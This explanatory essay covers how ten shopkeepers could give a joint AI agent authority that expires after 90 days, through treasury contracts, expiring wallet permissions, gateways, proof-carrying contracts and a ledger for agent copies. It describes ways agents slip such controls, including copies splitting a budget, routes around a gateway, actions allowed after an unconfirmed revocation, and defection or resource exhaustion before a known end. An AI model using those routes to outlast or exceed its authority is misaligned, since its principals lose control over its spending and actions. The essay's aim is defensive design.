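The puzzle's maker has a shortcut because they know the two primes whose product is n. Take n = 77, which is 7 × 11, and t = 10. Starting from 2, ten squarings modulo 77 give 4, 16, 25, 9, 4, 16, 25, 9, 4 and 16. The maker instead works out 2¹⁰ = 1,024, divides by (7 − 1) × (11 − 1) = 60 to get the remainder 4, and computes 2⁴ = 16. In practice n has hundreds of digits, so nobody else can find the primes easily and the results don't repeat so soon.

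A time-lock puzzle is a poor way to set a calendar deadline, though, because someone would have to run a computer for 90 days to open a message on day 91, and a faster machine would finish early.

The other way is to have trusted parties release keys on schedule. Gailly, Melissaris and Romailler (2023) built a modern version on the League of Entropy, a group of organisations that jointly run a randomness beacon, a service that publishes a new unpredictable number at regular intervals, called rounds. Each number is also the group's threshold signature on the current round number. Anyone can encrypt a message to a future round, and that round's signature is the key that opens it. As *tlock* explains, the group does nothing for any particular message, because anyone can use the one signature it publishes each round to open everything locked to that round.

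The ten shopkeepers could sign an order on day 1 telling their bank to close the joint account, encrypt it so that no one can decrypt it until day 91, and give copies to several people. From day 91, anyone with a copy could decrypt the order and deliver it, even if the shopkeepers were no longer speaking to each other. Encryption helps only if whoever carries out the order would otherwise act on it immediately, so the shopkeepers don't need it if their bank accepts post-dated orders.

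Renewal creates another difficulty, because nobody can recall an encrypted order once copies have been distributed. If the ten renew on day 80, the order to close the account still opens on day 91. The order therefore has to include a condition that it applies only if they did not renew the first term, and the bank has to check whether they did.

drand's *What is Timelock Encryption?*, a page from the project behind the beacon's software, lists other weaknesses. The network started with 18 organisations running 22 machines, and enough of them acting together could open messages early. If the League shut down, its members would delete their keys, and messages locked to later rounds would probably stay locked for good. The encryption also isn't designed to withstand quantum computers.

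Time-lock encryption can keep a supplier's price list unreadable until day 91, but it can't make the joint agent forget a list it has already read or disable a private key it already has.

The beacon may be more useful for proving that a signature is recent. If the treasury contract required every renewal signature to include a beacon value from the past 15 days, members could not sign renewals months ahead, just as a weekly random number stops them from preparing heartbeats in advance. drand's *Verifying the quicknet beacons on Ethereum* (2025) explains how an Ethereum upgrade now lets a contract check these values itself.

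### What the contract cannot return

The contract can divide only what it still holds. Suppose the joint agent has spent $250,000 on stock, lent $300,000 through a different smart contract, and left $450,000 in the treasury. Each of the ten shopkeepers can then claim $45,000. The treasury may also hold a token that represents the loan, but the claim function above pays out only dollars, so the token would be stuck there. The shopkeepers could forbid investments, or require the agent to end them by day 75, when it also stops placing new orders.

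The contract cannot control goods in a warehouse, prepaid computing or money at an ordinary bank. It only partly controls the stablecoins, because their issuer can freeze them. Hu and Fangting count such freezes among the few controls that outsiders would have over an agent nobody can shut down. In the shopkeepers' case, a freeze would also block the payout.

Debts cause the opposite problem, where the contract returns too much. If the $40,000 order from day 89 is still unpaid at the deadline, the guard blocks the payment and the shopkeepers can claim the money owed to the supplier. One solution is for the agent to move the $40,000 into a separate contract when it places the order. That contract pays the supplier when the goods arrive, or returns the money if they don't. Somebody still has to confirm the delivery, because the contract can't detect it.

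A general reserve would be simpler. The treasury could hold back 10% until day 120 and pay bills from it if seven principals approve. But principals who have stopped paying attention may be no more likely to approve bills than renewals.

Imprecise block times hardly matter in a 90-day term. Ethereum adds a block about every 12 seconds, and Bitcoin allows a block's stated time to be up to two hours ahead of the network's clock. Delays matter more, and Kambakhsh notes that slow networks and dishonest block producers can both keep a transaction from running on time. A delay is usually an inconvenience for a payment or a claim, but if the seventh member signs the renewal a minute before the deadline and the network takes two minutes to include it, the coalition ends.

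### Code that nobody can change

In the claim function, the contract records the payment before it sends the money. The order looks unimportant, but reversing it could lose most of the treasury. When a contract sends ether to another contract, the recipient's code runs before the sender's function finishes. A dishonest member could use that moment to call the claim function again. With $1,000,000 in the treasury and no payment yet on record, the first call would pay $100,000, the second $90,000 and the third $81,000. Ten such calls would take

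1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 65%

of the money. The attack on The DAO exploited a flaw of this type, known as reentrancy. Most stablecoins don't run the recipient's code, so a treasury that holds only those is less exposed.

If the ten discover such a mistake on day 20, they can correct it only if the contract allows upgrades. The contracts of Tornado Cash, a service that hides the link between a payment's sender and recipient, permanently use a mathematical curve called BN254, which is now too weak to trust. In December 2026, the Ethereum Foundation told Tornado Cash users to withdraw their money, according to The Block's *Ethereum Foundation says widely used cryptography is weak* (2026). The service's pools of ether held about $444 million. Railgun, a similar service with about $100 million, uses the same curve but can be upgraded by a vote within seven days.

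Whoever can upgrade the treasury contract can also delete its deadline. If the joint agent holds the upgrade key, it can remove the 90-day term whenever it chooses. The ten members could instead require seven signatures and a two-week wait for any upgrade, and let each member withdraw their share during the wait. Members who dislike a change could then leave before it takes effect.

A coalition with a short term may not need upgrades. The ten could write a fresh contract for each renewal, correct any known mistakes in it, and move the remaining money into it. An error could then last 90 days at most, although every new version might introduce another. This seems better than an upgrade key for ordinary bugs, but it doesn't help if a flaw lets someone take the money on day 20.

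The treasury would also depend on Ethereum's ordinary signatures. OpenAI and Anthropic jointly announced that their researchers had found weaknesses in some of the internet's cryptography while testing unreleased AI models. They said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public and have kept the details secret. The Block's *Solana, Ethereum and other major blockchains advance post-quantum roadmaps* (2026) quotes Justin Drake, a researcher at the Ethereum Foundation, who guessed that forging such a signature has gone from impossible to extremely expensive. He told people with less than $10 million that they need not act yet. He also suspects that BLS12-381, the curve behind the League of Entropy's beacon, is more vulnerable. If so, attackers might eventually be able to open time-locked messages early.

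### Permissions that expire in a wallet

The shopkeepers might prefer an existing wallet to a contract of their own. Modern wallets can give an agent limited permission to spend, often with an end date, but spending doesn't always stop on that date. *Signed, Valid, and Unauthorized* (You, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) compares what such permissions appear to allow with what their contracts actually do. The table covers five common kinds of permission, each set to expire on day 90 where possible.

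| Permission | What its date limits | Can somebody spend after day 90? |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary token approval | It has no date | Yes, until the owner cancels it |
| EIP-2612 permit | When somebody may submit it | Yes, if somebody submitted it in time |
| Permit2 allowance | Spending | No, but until then the spender chooses who gets the money |
| ERC-3009 transfer | The transfer itself | No |
| ERC-7710 delegation with a time limit | Each use | No |

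The EIP-2612 permit, which lets an owner approve a spender with a signature, has the most misleading deadline. It limits only when the signature can be submitted, not how long the approval lasts. In one test, You and colleagues used a permit for $285.09 with a deadline about 31 hours away. Their simulated attacker submitted it immediately and took the money almost 32 days later, 30 days after the buyer's authorisation had ended.

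The researchers generated 2,130 permissions and ran almost 63,000 attack programs against them on a local copy of the contracts. In 1,680 cases an attacker could make a transfer that the buyer had not allowed, and 265 of these permissions had passed checks of both the displayed details and the addresses. The researchers' checker, which works out everything a permission makes possible, rejected all 1,680 and accepted the other 450. The permissions were artificial, so the results don't show how often real agents receive bad ones.

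You et al. conclude that a safe permission must fix who gets paid, cap the total, and limit when the transfer can happen. The cap has to cover the whole term, because a limit of $1,000 a day allows $90,000 over 90 days.

Their work also exposes a gap that the shopkeepers could easily leave in their contract. The spend function above can only send money. If it could also approve other spenders, the joint agent could give a supplier an ordinary approval on day 89, and the supplier could collect on day 120 if the money was still there. The token's contract would make that transfer without running the treasury's guard.

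Standards for agents' wallets now let permissions expire but don't require it. Ethereum's *ERC-7715*, a draft standard for requesting permissions from a wallet, makes the end date an optional rule and leaves enforcement to the wallet. In its example of what a wallet might support, one of three permission types has no expiry option. MetaMask, a popular wallet, supports the standard through its *Advanced Permissions*, and TokenPocket, another wallet, mainly supports the expiry rule.

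*Toward Web 4.0* (2026) finds that few wallet standards address AI agents directly; ERC-7710 is one exception. The paper also describes a security audit of a wallet with temporary keys for limited tasks. One error gave all the keys the same permissions, and another let a key with a spending limit empty the account. An expiry date would have limited how long each key worked, but a key can empty an account in a day.

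Expiring permissions can also replace a joint treasury. Each shopkeeper could keep $100,000 in their own wallet and let the joint agent spend up to that amount until day 90. On day 91, any unspent money would already be in its owner's wallet, so nobody would have to call a contract function to return it. But any shopkeeper could empty their wallet on day 30, so the joint agent couldn't be sure of having the full $1 million. A supplier asked to ship $40,000 of stock on credit would have good reason to prefer the treasury contract.

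## Gateways that stop serving the joint agent at a deadline

A treasury contract or an expiring wallet permission protects only the money it covers. The joint agent also emails orders, rents computers and reads the shops' sales figures, and each of these would need its own date check. A gateway is a system outside the agent that puts these checks in one place. The agent's protected actions must pass through the gateway, which can refuse them.

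Suppose the ten shopkeepers give a gateway, instead of the joint agent, the bank password, the cloud host's API key and the key that signs orders. To pay a supplier, the joint agent sends the gateway a request. The gateway checks the payee, the amount and the date, then uses the password to make the payment. From day 91 it refuses every request. An API key with no end date is much less dangerous here because the joint agent never has a copy. Even a supplier that never checks dates will stop receiving orders.

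### Every route has to pass the gateway

A gateway can stop a joint agent at a deadline only if the agent has no other way to act. Security engineers call this requirement complete mediation, which means that every protected action must pass through a checker the agent does not control.

Designs for ordinary gateways already exist. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* (2026), a design for agents that manage cloud software, places a gateway between the agents and all their tools, and between the agents themselves. The gateway checks each request's details as well as the tool's name, because a permitted command to resize a service can shut it down if the requested size is zero. It also limits how many requests an agent can make. Enforcing a coalition's term would add one more check, comparing the current date with the term's end date.

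Finding all the routes is harder. *ZeroGate* (2026) lists some that a gateway must cover, including automatic retries, spare credentials, direct calls to a service and background programs. It recommends that operators try to reach a service directly with the agent's own credentials, then switch the gateway off and confirm that nothing gets through. A log of the agent's actions is no substitute, since it doesn't block anything. The operating system can help close the other routes. In a test in *Stop Means Stop* (2026), it refused every network connection from a tool except the one to the gateway.

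Developers can also be wrong about how much they have covered. *Governed MCP* (2026), which describes a gateway built into an operating system, withdraws an earlier claim that the gateway covered all 123 paths. Software running inside the system made a new count and found 59 paths, of which the gateway covered 43. The shopkeepers should therefore test their gateway before any money depends on it.

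### A contract that closes itself

*Proof-Carrying Contracts* (Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi, 2026) combines a gateway with a deadline and a refund. In its main example, a family hires a travel agency's AI agent to arrange a three-night trip and a visa within 30 days. The agent may commit at most €2,000, send the family's passport only to the consulate, and book only hotels rated at least 7 out of 10. The agency's €300 fee is held in escrow.

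The agent runs inside the Airlock, a sealed software environment that holds the passport and the fee. The agent can affect the outside world only through a fixed list of tools, and each request to use one must include a mathematical proof that the request keeps to the contract. A small program checks the proof, and the Airlock carries out the request only if the proof is correct. Otherwise the agent gets an error message and can try something else.

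In a sample session, the agent wants to book a hotel that pays the agency a commission. The Airlock rejects the booking because the hotel has no rating. The agent then requests a rating from an AI model that both sides chose when they signed, and the model gives the hotel a 5. A second request returns the same recorded 5. Later, the agent receives an email with instructions to send the passport to an unapproved address, and the Airlock rejects the request to send it. The Airlock doesn't need to detect the conflict of interest or the malicious email, because neither the booking request nor the passport request has a valid proof.

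The statement to prove has roughly this form, where C stands for the contract's rules:

for every state s′ that the request could lead to, C(s′) is true.

The possible states include those partway through the action, and the proof must cover every starting state consistent with what the agent can see. For a payment, the proof is usually arithmetic. If the agent has already committed b euros and a new payment could cost up to q with fees, it must prove that b + q ≤ 2,000. The agent can divide the budget as it chooses. A fixed limit of €600 a night would also keep the total under €2,000, but it would forbid spending €900 on one night and €500 on each of the next two.

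The rules must hold throughout an action, so a request that might still be running at the deadline has no valid proof and can't start.

Between requests, the Airlock runs a control step that the agent can't call or block. The control step reads the clock and works out whether it is safe to wait for another round. In a version for rented computers, if the time is t, each wait lasts p, shutting down takes up to h and the deadline is d, it waits only if

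t + p + h ≤ d.

Suppose the joint agent's computers take up to two hours to stop, the control step runs every ten minutes, and the deadline is midnight. At 9:50 p.m. the Airlock can still wait for the next step, but at 10 p.m. it has to start closing. It also keeps enough money for the shutdown. If the computers cost $60 an hour, it needs $130 to wait ten minutes and then take two hours to stop them.

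In the travel example, the agent can collect the fee before the deadline by proving that it has booked the rooms and that the consulate has granted the visa. If the deadline comes first, the Airlock automatically ends the contract and refunds the €300 to the family.

### What the theorem guarantees

Ciliberto and colleagues proved that if a contract with deadline d starts, then either its settlement (the payout for a finished job) or its termination begins by d. This holds for every agent and for any requests and proofs it submits, provided that:

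- the proof checker accepts only true statements;
- the description of each tool covers everything that can happen while the tool runs;
- the control step starts the contract within its rules and keeps it there;
- the Airlock runs its program as written;
- the Airlock's records remain true of the outside world;
- the written rules are enough to give the protection the parties want;
- the agent can affect the outside world and the Airlock's records only through requests that the Airlock carries out.

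The proof relies on rules that Ciliberto and colleagues have shown to hold at every moment. One rule is that an active contract's clock reads no later than d, so the contract can't be active after d. Only the settlement and termination procedures can end it, so one of them must have started by then. The researchers also provide a version of their proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step.

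None of the assumptions is about the agent's goals, honesty or intelligence. The last is about the agent's environment and amounts to complete mediation. Without it, an agent could send money directly while the Airlock was waiting between requests, and the Airlock's records would no longer match the account.

Whether the assumptions about tools and records hold depends partly on outsiders. If a payment company charges more than the limit it was given, the budget can be exceeded even though the proof is correct. The written rules can also differ from what people meant. Ciliberto and colleagues give the example of a contract that requires a flight and a hotel but not matching dates. The theorem guarantees only that closing begins on time, so a bank could still delay the refund.

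### A version for the ten shopkeepers

The paper covers one agent under one contract and leaves groups of agents to a second paper. Its design could fit a joint agent fairly well, because a joint agent is a single system. It would fit less well if the ten agents stayed separate and shared only a bank account. The table adapts the travel contract to the coalition, but nobody has tested this version.

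| | Travel contract | Coalition contract |
|---|---|---|
| Who signs | The family and the agency | The ten principals |
| What the Airlock holds | A passport and a €300 fee | Access to the $1,000,000, the cloud host's key and the order-signing key |
| Main rules | €2,000 limit, passport only to the consulate, hotels rated 7 or more | $1,000,000 limit, approved suppliers only |
| Deadline | 30 days | 90 days |
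| What happens at the deadline | The family gets the €300 back | The computers stop, and each principal gets a tenth of the uncommitted money |

The last row refers to uncommitted money because some bills arrive late. In Ciliberto and colleagues' payment system, the Airlock records the maximum cost of each payment before it sends the instruction, and never deletes the record. The records therefore cover charges that arrive after the contract has closed, as long as the payment company respects its limits and accepts no new instructions. If the treasury has $600,000 left at the deadline and owes a supplier $40,000, the Airlock can return $56,000 to each shopkeeper and leave $40,000 for the supplier. The simple treasury contract would have let the shopkeepers claim the full $600,000.

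To renew, the principals would sign a new contract before the old one expired. The joint agent couldn't extend the deadline on its own, because the deadline is one of the rules it has to prove it is following.

An ordinary gateway can compare two dates without any proofs, so requiring proofs is hard to justify for the deadline alone. Proofs are more useful if the ten want to give the joint agent a lot of freedom within strict limits. But somebody has to write the contract in a formal language and describe what each tool can do. The joint agent also has to find its proofs in time, which should be easy for a simple payment but may not be for a complicated deal. Ciliberto and colleagues have not yet measured how often agents would succeed.

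### Copies, successors and old versions

A gateway must also track which agent is making each request, because a joint agent might copy itself, replace itself with a new version or restore an old one. *Authorization for Self-Modifying AI Agent Populations* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) shows how this can defeat a spending limit. An agent that may spend 100 units creates two successors. A checker examines each one, finds it no more powerful than the original and gives it the original's permissions. Each approval looks reasonable on its own, but the two successors can now spend 200 units between them.

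If one copy can read private data and another can send messages to outsiders, together they can leak the data. If a computer crashes halfway through a replacement, the old and new versions may both be active. Restoring last month's version could also bring back its unspent budget.

Zhu and Wang's solution is a central ledger that the agents can't change. Every version gets a new number, even if its code is identical to an earlier one. When a version splits, the ledger retires it and activates its successors in a single step. The successors' budgets can total no more than the original had left, so an agent that has spent 25 of its 100 units can pass on at most 75 among its successors. Restoring an old version doesn't restore money that the agent has spent.

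The ledger also keeps a list for each version, containing that version and its ancestors. If version 1 created version 2, which created version 5, version 5's list is {1, 2, 5}. To cut off version 1 and everything descended from it, the ledger adds 1 to a permanent list of cancelled versions. The gateway refuses any request from a version whose list contains a cancelled number. A copy that has been offline for a month doesn't need to receive a message about the cancellation, because the gateway will refuse its next request.

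Zhu and Wang designed this for revocation, but the ledger could also cancel version 1 automatically at the end of day 90. Their method for restarting under new authority would suit a renewal, because it requires a fresh grant from somebody the agent doesn't control and every old version must be inactive first. If seven shopkeepers sign the grant, the joint agent can continue with the same code under a new number. Otherwise none of its copies can act through the gateway.

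Zhu and Wang tested the ledger on 32 scripted cases, 14 that it should allow and 18 that it should refuse. It got all of them right with each of two ways of sending commands. A simpler rule that checked each successor separately got 29 right, and one of its errors let two copies receive the same budget. A rule that refused any changed agent blocked all 18 violations but also all 14 legitimate changes. They also interrupted a replacement at 16 points, and each time the ledger recovered with exactly one active version.

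Finally, they connected the ledger to two public systems for self-modifying agents, OurArk and the Darwin Gödel Machine. In each case, the ledger let one modified agent take over and then refused a request from its predecessor. They didn't run the Darwin Gödel Machine's full process of repeated self-improvement, and the prototype doesn't check callers' signatures. The tests are good evidence that the rules work as designed, but they don't show how the ledger would perform with thousands of copies.

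In this model every successor has exactly one parent, so the model doesn't cover merging the authority of several agents. The ten principals can avoid this problem at the start by granting the joint agent its authority directly instead of letting it inherit authority from their ten agents. But if the joint agent later absorbs an eleventh shop's agent, the principals would have to issue a new grant for the combined agent.

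### Closing several gateways

A large coalition may use several gateways, for example one at the bank and another at the cloud host. To end the coalition's authority early, somebody has to notify every gateway, and a report that the message arrived can be misleading. Liu, Yu and Zhang (2026) tested this with eight gateways in *Revocation Is Not Complete at Receipt*. Two servers received revocation messages, and each passed them on to four of the gateways. The researchers then blocked the connection between one server and its gateways.

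That server still confirmed that it had received and stored each message, but its four gateways kept working. In each of 30 rounds, 112 of the 225 calls that should have failed created a file or a database entry. A second run on separate machines gave the same result. The proportion reflects how the researchers divided the calls between the gateways, so it doesn't measure how often such faults happen. In another test, an AI agent chose its own actions after the revocation. The gateways refused all 31 of its later calls when the connections worked, but with the fault they allowed 344, and 145 of these changed something.

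Liu and colleagues therefore count a revocation as complete only when every gateway on an agreed list has confirmed that it is refusing requests and a separate check of the files and databases has found no new changes during an agreed period. They also point out that no message can update a gateway that is permanently cut off.

A planned lapse avoids most of this difficulty, because each gateway can store the end date from the start. A gateway that misses a renewal will refuse a coalition that still has authority, but somebody will probably notice and fix it.

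Gateways need more coordination to enforce spending limits than deadlines. If the treasury has $50,000 left and two gateways keep separate copies of the balance, each could approve a $50,000 payment. *ZeroGate* warns that copied databases can't enforce a shared limit. The gateways would need to use one ledger and refuse payments when they can't reach it.

### What a gateway cannot reach

If the joint agent opened an account with another cloud host on day 20 and kept the password, closing the gateway on day 91 won't affect that account. A supplier might also accept orders from any email address, or a shopkeeper might pass on the joint agent's messages by hand. The ten original agents may continue to buy together through their own accounts.

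Like an expired credential, a closed gateway can't stop a payment that the bank has already accepted or make the joint agent forget a supplier's prices. But while it's open, a gateway can limit what the agent learns. In the travel example, the agent can have the passport sent to the consulate without seeing its contents. The shopkeepers' gateway could also send customers' addresses to a delivery company without showing them to the joint agent. This wouldn't work for price lists, which the agent has to read to do its job. If the agent runs on an outside company's AI model, that company also receives whatever the agent reads.

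### Who runs it, and what happens when it fails

A company with ten agents can run its own gateway, but ten independent shopkeepers have to choose someone to run theirs. Whoever controls the gateway could keep it open after day 90 or close it early. Ciliberto and colleagues reduce the need for trust with remote attestation, in which a computer's hardware provides signed evidence of which software it is running. Anyone can then host the Airlock, because the parties can check that it runs the program they agreed on. But attestation doesn't prevent the host from switching the computer off, so the host's incentives still matter.

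If the gateway breaks on day 40, buying stops until somebody repairs it. A failure on day 90 is worse in some ways because nothing starts the refund and the rented computers keep running up charges, although the joint agent still can't place orders. Ciliberto and colleagues suggest protections that keep working when the Airlock pauses, such as a lease that expires unless the Airlock renews it. The cloud host could stop the computers if it hasn't heard from the gateway for an hour, and the bank could end the gateway's access after day 90 whether or not the gateway is working.

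The ten shopkeepers also need another way to get their money back, such as an order to the bank signed by seven of them. Because such an order bypasses the gateway, the bank should accept it only for payments to the shopkeepers' own accounts.

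## How long the term should be and whether its end should be known

A gateway or a treasury contract enforces whatever end date the principals choose, and so far the shopkeepers' 90 days have been arbitrary. A shorter term would end a bad coalition sooner, but the ten would have to renew a good one more often.

### Balancing renewals against overrun

Suppose that each renewal costs the ten c dollars' worth of time, and that the coalition goes wrong λ times a year on average. From then until it expires, it does harm at a rate of h dollars a year. With a term of L years, the ten renew 1/L times a year, which costs c/L. A problem is equally likely to start at any point in a term, so it lasts half a term on average. The total yearly cost is therefore about

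c/L + λhL/2.

A longer term reduces the first part and increases the second. The total is lowest when the two parts are equal, at

L = √(2c/(λh)).

The same square root appears in the standard formula for how much stock a shop should order at a time, which balances the cost of placing orders against the cost of storage.

Suppose reading the account and signing takes $20 worth of each person's time, so c = $200. The coalition goes wrong once every ten years on average (λ = 0.1), and the joint agent then wastes $1,000 a day (h = $365,000 a year). The best term is then about 38 days.

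| Term | Renewals, per year | Expected harm, per year | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 days | $10,430 | $350 | $10,780 |
| 30 days | $2,430 | $1,500 | $3,930 |
| 38 days | $1,920 | $1,900 | $3,820 |
| 60 days | $1,220 | $3,000 | $4,220 |
| 90 days | $810 | $4,500 | $5,310 |

Any term from 30 to 60 days costs at most about 10% more than the best term, so rough guesses are good enough. A fourfold error in h changes the best term only by a factor of two. The best term would be 90 days if a bad joint agent wasted about $180 a day.

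The formula assumes that problems start at a steady rate, that nobody revokes the authority early, that the ten always notice a problem when they renew, and that the harm stops when the term ends. If they notice only half the time, some problems last for several terms, and the best term falls to about 22 days. But shortening the term makes things worse if people miss problems because they have to renew so often. A relying party that is always two days late adds about $200 a year to the cost whatever the term's length, so it doesn't change which term is best.

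The cost c should also include the risk of lapsing by accident. With careful but forgetful members, a rule that requires all ten signatures fails about 40% of the time. If restarting the coalition costs $5,000, this risk adds $2,000 to c and lengthens the best term to about 127 days. A seven-of-ten rule adds only about $5.

### Sudden and irreversible harm

If the joint agent can lose the whole treasury in an hour, the harm is done long before any plausible term ends, so the expected loss is λ times the size of the treasury, regardless of L. A shorter term helps only if the renewal check can catch warning signs beforehand. Otherwise the ten need spending caps, or a smaller treasury that they top up at each renewal.

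Irreversible harm that takes time to arrive is easier to include in the formula. If a joint agent that has gone wrong has a 1% chance each day of losing the full $1 million, the average loss is $10,000 a day, and the best term falls to about 12 days. The formula counts only average losses, so people who could not recover from losing $100,000 should choose a still shorter term.

Harm can also build up gradually. If the daily waste starts at zero and grows by $100 each day, the average harm from one problem rises with the square of the term, and the best term is about 28 days.

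### Why a known last day can matter

The formula treats the coalition's behaviour as fixed, but a known end date can change it. Suppose the ten agents stay separate and each week tell one another the best prices they have found. For any two of them, sharing might work like a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by not cooperating, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if neither does. If both share, each gets 65 points. If only one shares, it gets 10 and the other gets 100. If neither shares, each gets 35.

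In the last week, an agent loses nothing later by withholding its prices, so it has no reason to share them. Both agents can foresee this, so they know that sharing in the second-last week won't lead to cooperation in the last. They therefore withhold their prices that week too, and the same reasoning rules out cooperation in every earlier week. Game theorists call this backward induction.

It has nowhere to start if any week may be the last. Suppose that the coalition continues after each week with probability δ, and that an agent that keeps quiet once gets no more cooperation. Sharing every week earns 65/(1 − δ) points on average. Keeping quiet earns 100 once and 35 a week from then on. Sharing is at least as good if

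δ ≥ (100 − 65)/(100 − 35) ≈ 0.54.

A coalition with a one-in-13 chance of ending each week lasts about 90 days on average. Its δ is 0.92, well above the minimum.

A fixed term is less dangerous than this theory suggests if the principals can renew it. An agent that keeps quiet in week 13 gains 35 points, but if the coalition renews, the agent loses 30 points a week in the next term and perhaps in later ones. With these numbers, sharing earns the agent more points as long as the chance of renewal is above about 8%. The last days become risky mainly when everyone can see that too few principals will sign the renewal.

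A fully merged joint agent has no separate members who could turn on one another, but a known end can still change its plans. *Theory of Scene* (2026) describes language-model agents that share a fishery for a fixed, known term of 120 rounds. The best plan is to exhaust the fish in the final rounds, when preserving them no longer has any value. Similarly, a joint agent whose instructions reward buying stock but not returning money would do best to spend the whole treasury by day 90. Its suppliers also have less reason to send good stock if they expect no further orders.

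### Experiments with people

Dal Bó (2004), in *Cooperation under the Shadow of the Future*, tested the effect of a known end on 390 students who played for money. In some sessions, a roll of a four-sided die after each round decided whether the game continued. In others, the players knew they would play one, two or four rounds, which matched the average lengths of the random games.

In the first round, players cooperated 46% of the time when the game had a three-in-four chance of continuing, and 35% of the time when it had exactly four rounds. By the fourth round, these rates fell to 35% and 11%, and the 11% was about the same as in single-round games. Payoffs also affected cooperation. When the game had a one-in-two chance of continuing, both players cooperated 3% of the time with the payoffs above, for which this δ is too low, and 19% of the time with payoffs that lowered the minimum δ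 to 0.45.

People do not reason all the way back to the first round, at least not quickly. Embrey, Fréchette and Yuksel (2017), in *Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, had students play up to 30 games of four or eight rounds, each with a new partner. In the eight-round games with the payoffs most favourable to cooperation, first-round cooperation rose from 80% in the first 15 games to 88% in later games, while last-round cooperation fell from 9% to 3%. Most players learned to cooperate up to some round and then stop. The best reply to a partner who stops in round 6 is to stop in round 5, and the usual stopping point moved about one round earlier for every ten games.

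Their work also gives a reason not to make terms too short. They calculate how confident a player must be that its partner will return cooperation for cooperating to be worth trying. With the price-sharing payoffs and no hope of renewal, the threshold is about 7% for a 13-week term but 23% for a five-week one. Separate agents would therefore need more trust in each other under the 38-day term that looked best for a joint agent than under a 13-week term.

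Fast reactions help preserve cooperation. In *A Continuous Dilemma*, Friedman and Oprea (2012) let people change their choice at any moment during a 60-second game, and the typical rate of mutual cooperation was about 90%. When they divided the minute into eight rounds, the rate was less than half that. If an agent can respond within a second, its partner has little to gain from cheating first, unless a single action, such as a large transfer, is worth a lot.

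### Experiments with language models

Tests of AI agents give less consistent results. Affonso (2026), in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, ran 25 models through games that included a ten-round prisoner's dilemma with a known end. Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated 57% of the time in round 10, compared with 10 to 20% for people in similar games. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated more than half the time through round 9 and never in round 10. GPT-5 Nano almost never cooperated in any round. Cooperation changed sharply between model versions from the same company, so a coalition member that updates its model during a term may behave differently when the term ends.

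In *Beyond Nash Equilibrium*, Zheng, Zhou and Wang (2025) repeated Dal Bó's experiment with six models. The table shows the percentage of cooperative choices.

| Average length | People, fixed end | People, random end | Models, fixed end | Models, random end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 round | 10 | 9 | 16 | 33 |
| 2 rounds | 10 | 27 | 21 | 38 |
| 4 rounds | 21 | 38 | 24 | 38 |

The models cooperated more when the end was random, but the first row shows that this was partly due to wording. The models cooperated twice as often when the instructions described a game with no chance of continuing as when they described a game of one round, though the two games are the same. In *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models* (2025), two models moved in opposite directions when the chance of ending after each round rose to 75%. Gemini always defected, and OpenAI's model always cooperated. Designers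 therefore can't rely on a random end to make every agent behave better.

In a larger group, one agent may cause failure. Huynh, Pham and colleagues (2026), in *Cooperation Without Adaptation*, gave six agents ten rounds to pay 120 units into a shared pool, or risk losing all their savings. If each agent pays 2 units a round, the pool reaches exactly 120, so one agent that pays nothing in the last round leaves it at 118. Groups that paid exact shares often failed because of such shortfalls, while groups that had overpaid could absorb them. The ten shopkeepers should likewise collect money for final bills early and keep some in reserve.

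These games are short and artificial, and a longer simulation gave contrary evidence. *Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce* (2026) followed agents that traded for a simulated year. The odds of misaligned messages fell by about 10% every 30 days, although the researchers had expected them to rise towards the end. The researchers could not tell whether the agents had settled into routines or had less to gain from scheming late in the year.

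### Fixed, random and staggered ends

The ten can choose among several kinds of ending, and can combine some of them.

| Ending | Planning | Last-minute behaviour | People who depend on the coalition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed date | Easy, because everyone knows the date from day 1 | Cheating may pay in the last days if renewal looks unlikely | Suppliers and customers can prepare |
| Random date | Hard beyond the next week or so | No known last day to exploit | Orders may stop without notice |
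| Staggered dates | Members' dates are known, but the coalition's end depends on who renews | Each departing agent has its own last day | Warning signs appear as members leave |
| Winding-down period | Easy, but with less buying near the end | Less to gain each week | The most notice, and time to settle bills |

Ending a coalition at a random time requires credentials without a distant expiry date. A service could issue a new credential each week and stop when that week's number from a randomness beacon is divisible by 13. The coalition would have an 8% chance of ending after the first week and a 12% chance of lasting more than half a year. Nobody, including the joint agent, could know the date in advance.

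A problem that starts at a random moment lasts half a term on average under a fixed term, but about a full average term under a weekly draw, because the expected time left is the same however long the coalition has already run. In the cost formula this doubles the harm, so the best average term falls from 38 days to 27 and the lowest yearly cost rises by about 40%. Giving suppliers two weeks' notice would help them, but it would also reveal the last day two weeks ahead. Setting a latest possible date has a similar drawback, because backward induction can start from that date.

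Staggered expiry dates shorten the overrun without extra signing. Suppose each shopkeeper's authority lasts 90 days, the ten expiry dates are nine days apart, and relying parties require seven valid credentials. If everyone loses interest at once, authority ends when the fourth credential expires, which takes at most 36 days and about 32 on average. With a common date, it takes up to 90 days and 45 on average. Staggering also means that someone reads the joint agent's account every nine days and can warn the others.

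However, the ten never have to decide together whether they still want the coalition. It could continue for years through small renewals, and they would have to settle accounts separately with each member that leaves.

### Winding down

The shopkeepers could already stop new orders on day 75 and use the last 15 days to pay bills. But with separate agents, day 74 becomes the last day on which cheating is worth much. Powers that shrink gradually avoid this sudden drop.

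Suppose each week's stakes are a fraction s of the previous week's. Measured at this week's stakes, an agent that cheats gains 35 points now and loses 30s points next week, 30s² the week after, and so on. If the decline continues long enough, cooperating is at least as good as cheating when 30s/(1 − s) ≥ 35, which gives s ≥ 0.54. The probability δ has the same minimum, because lowering the stakes of future weeks reduces the value of cooperation in the same way as making those weeks less likely.

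Halving the spending limit every week would therefore be slightly too fast, while cutting it by a third would leave the agents enough to lose. At that rate, a weekly limit of $40,000 would fall to about $3,500 after six cuts. Agents could still apply strict backward induction from the final week, but the experiments with people suggest that it rarely reaches far back, and little money would be at stake in those last weeks.

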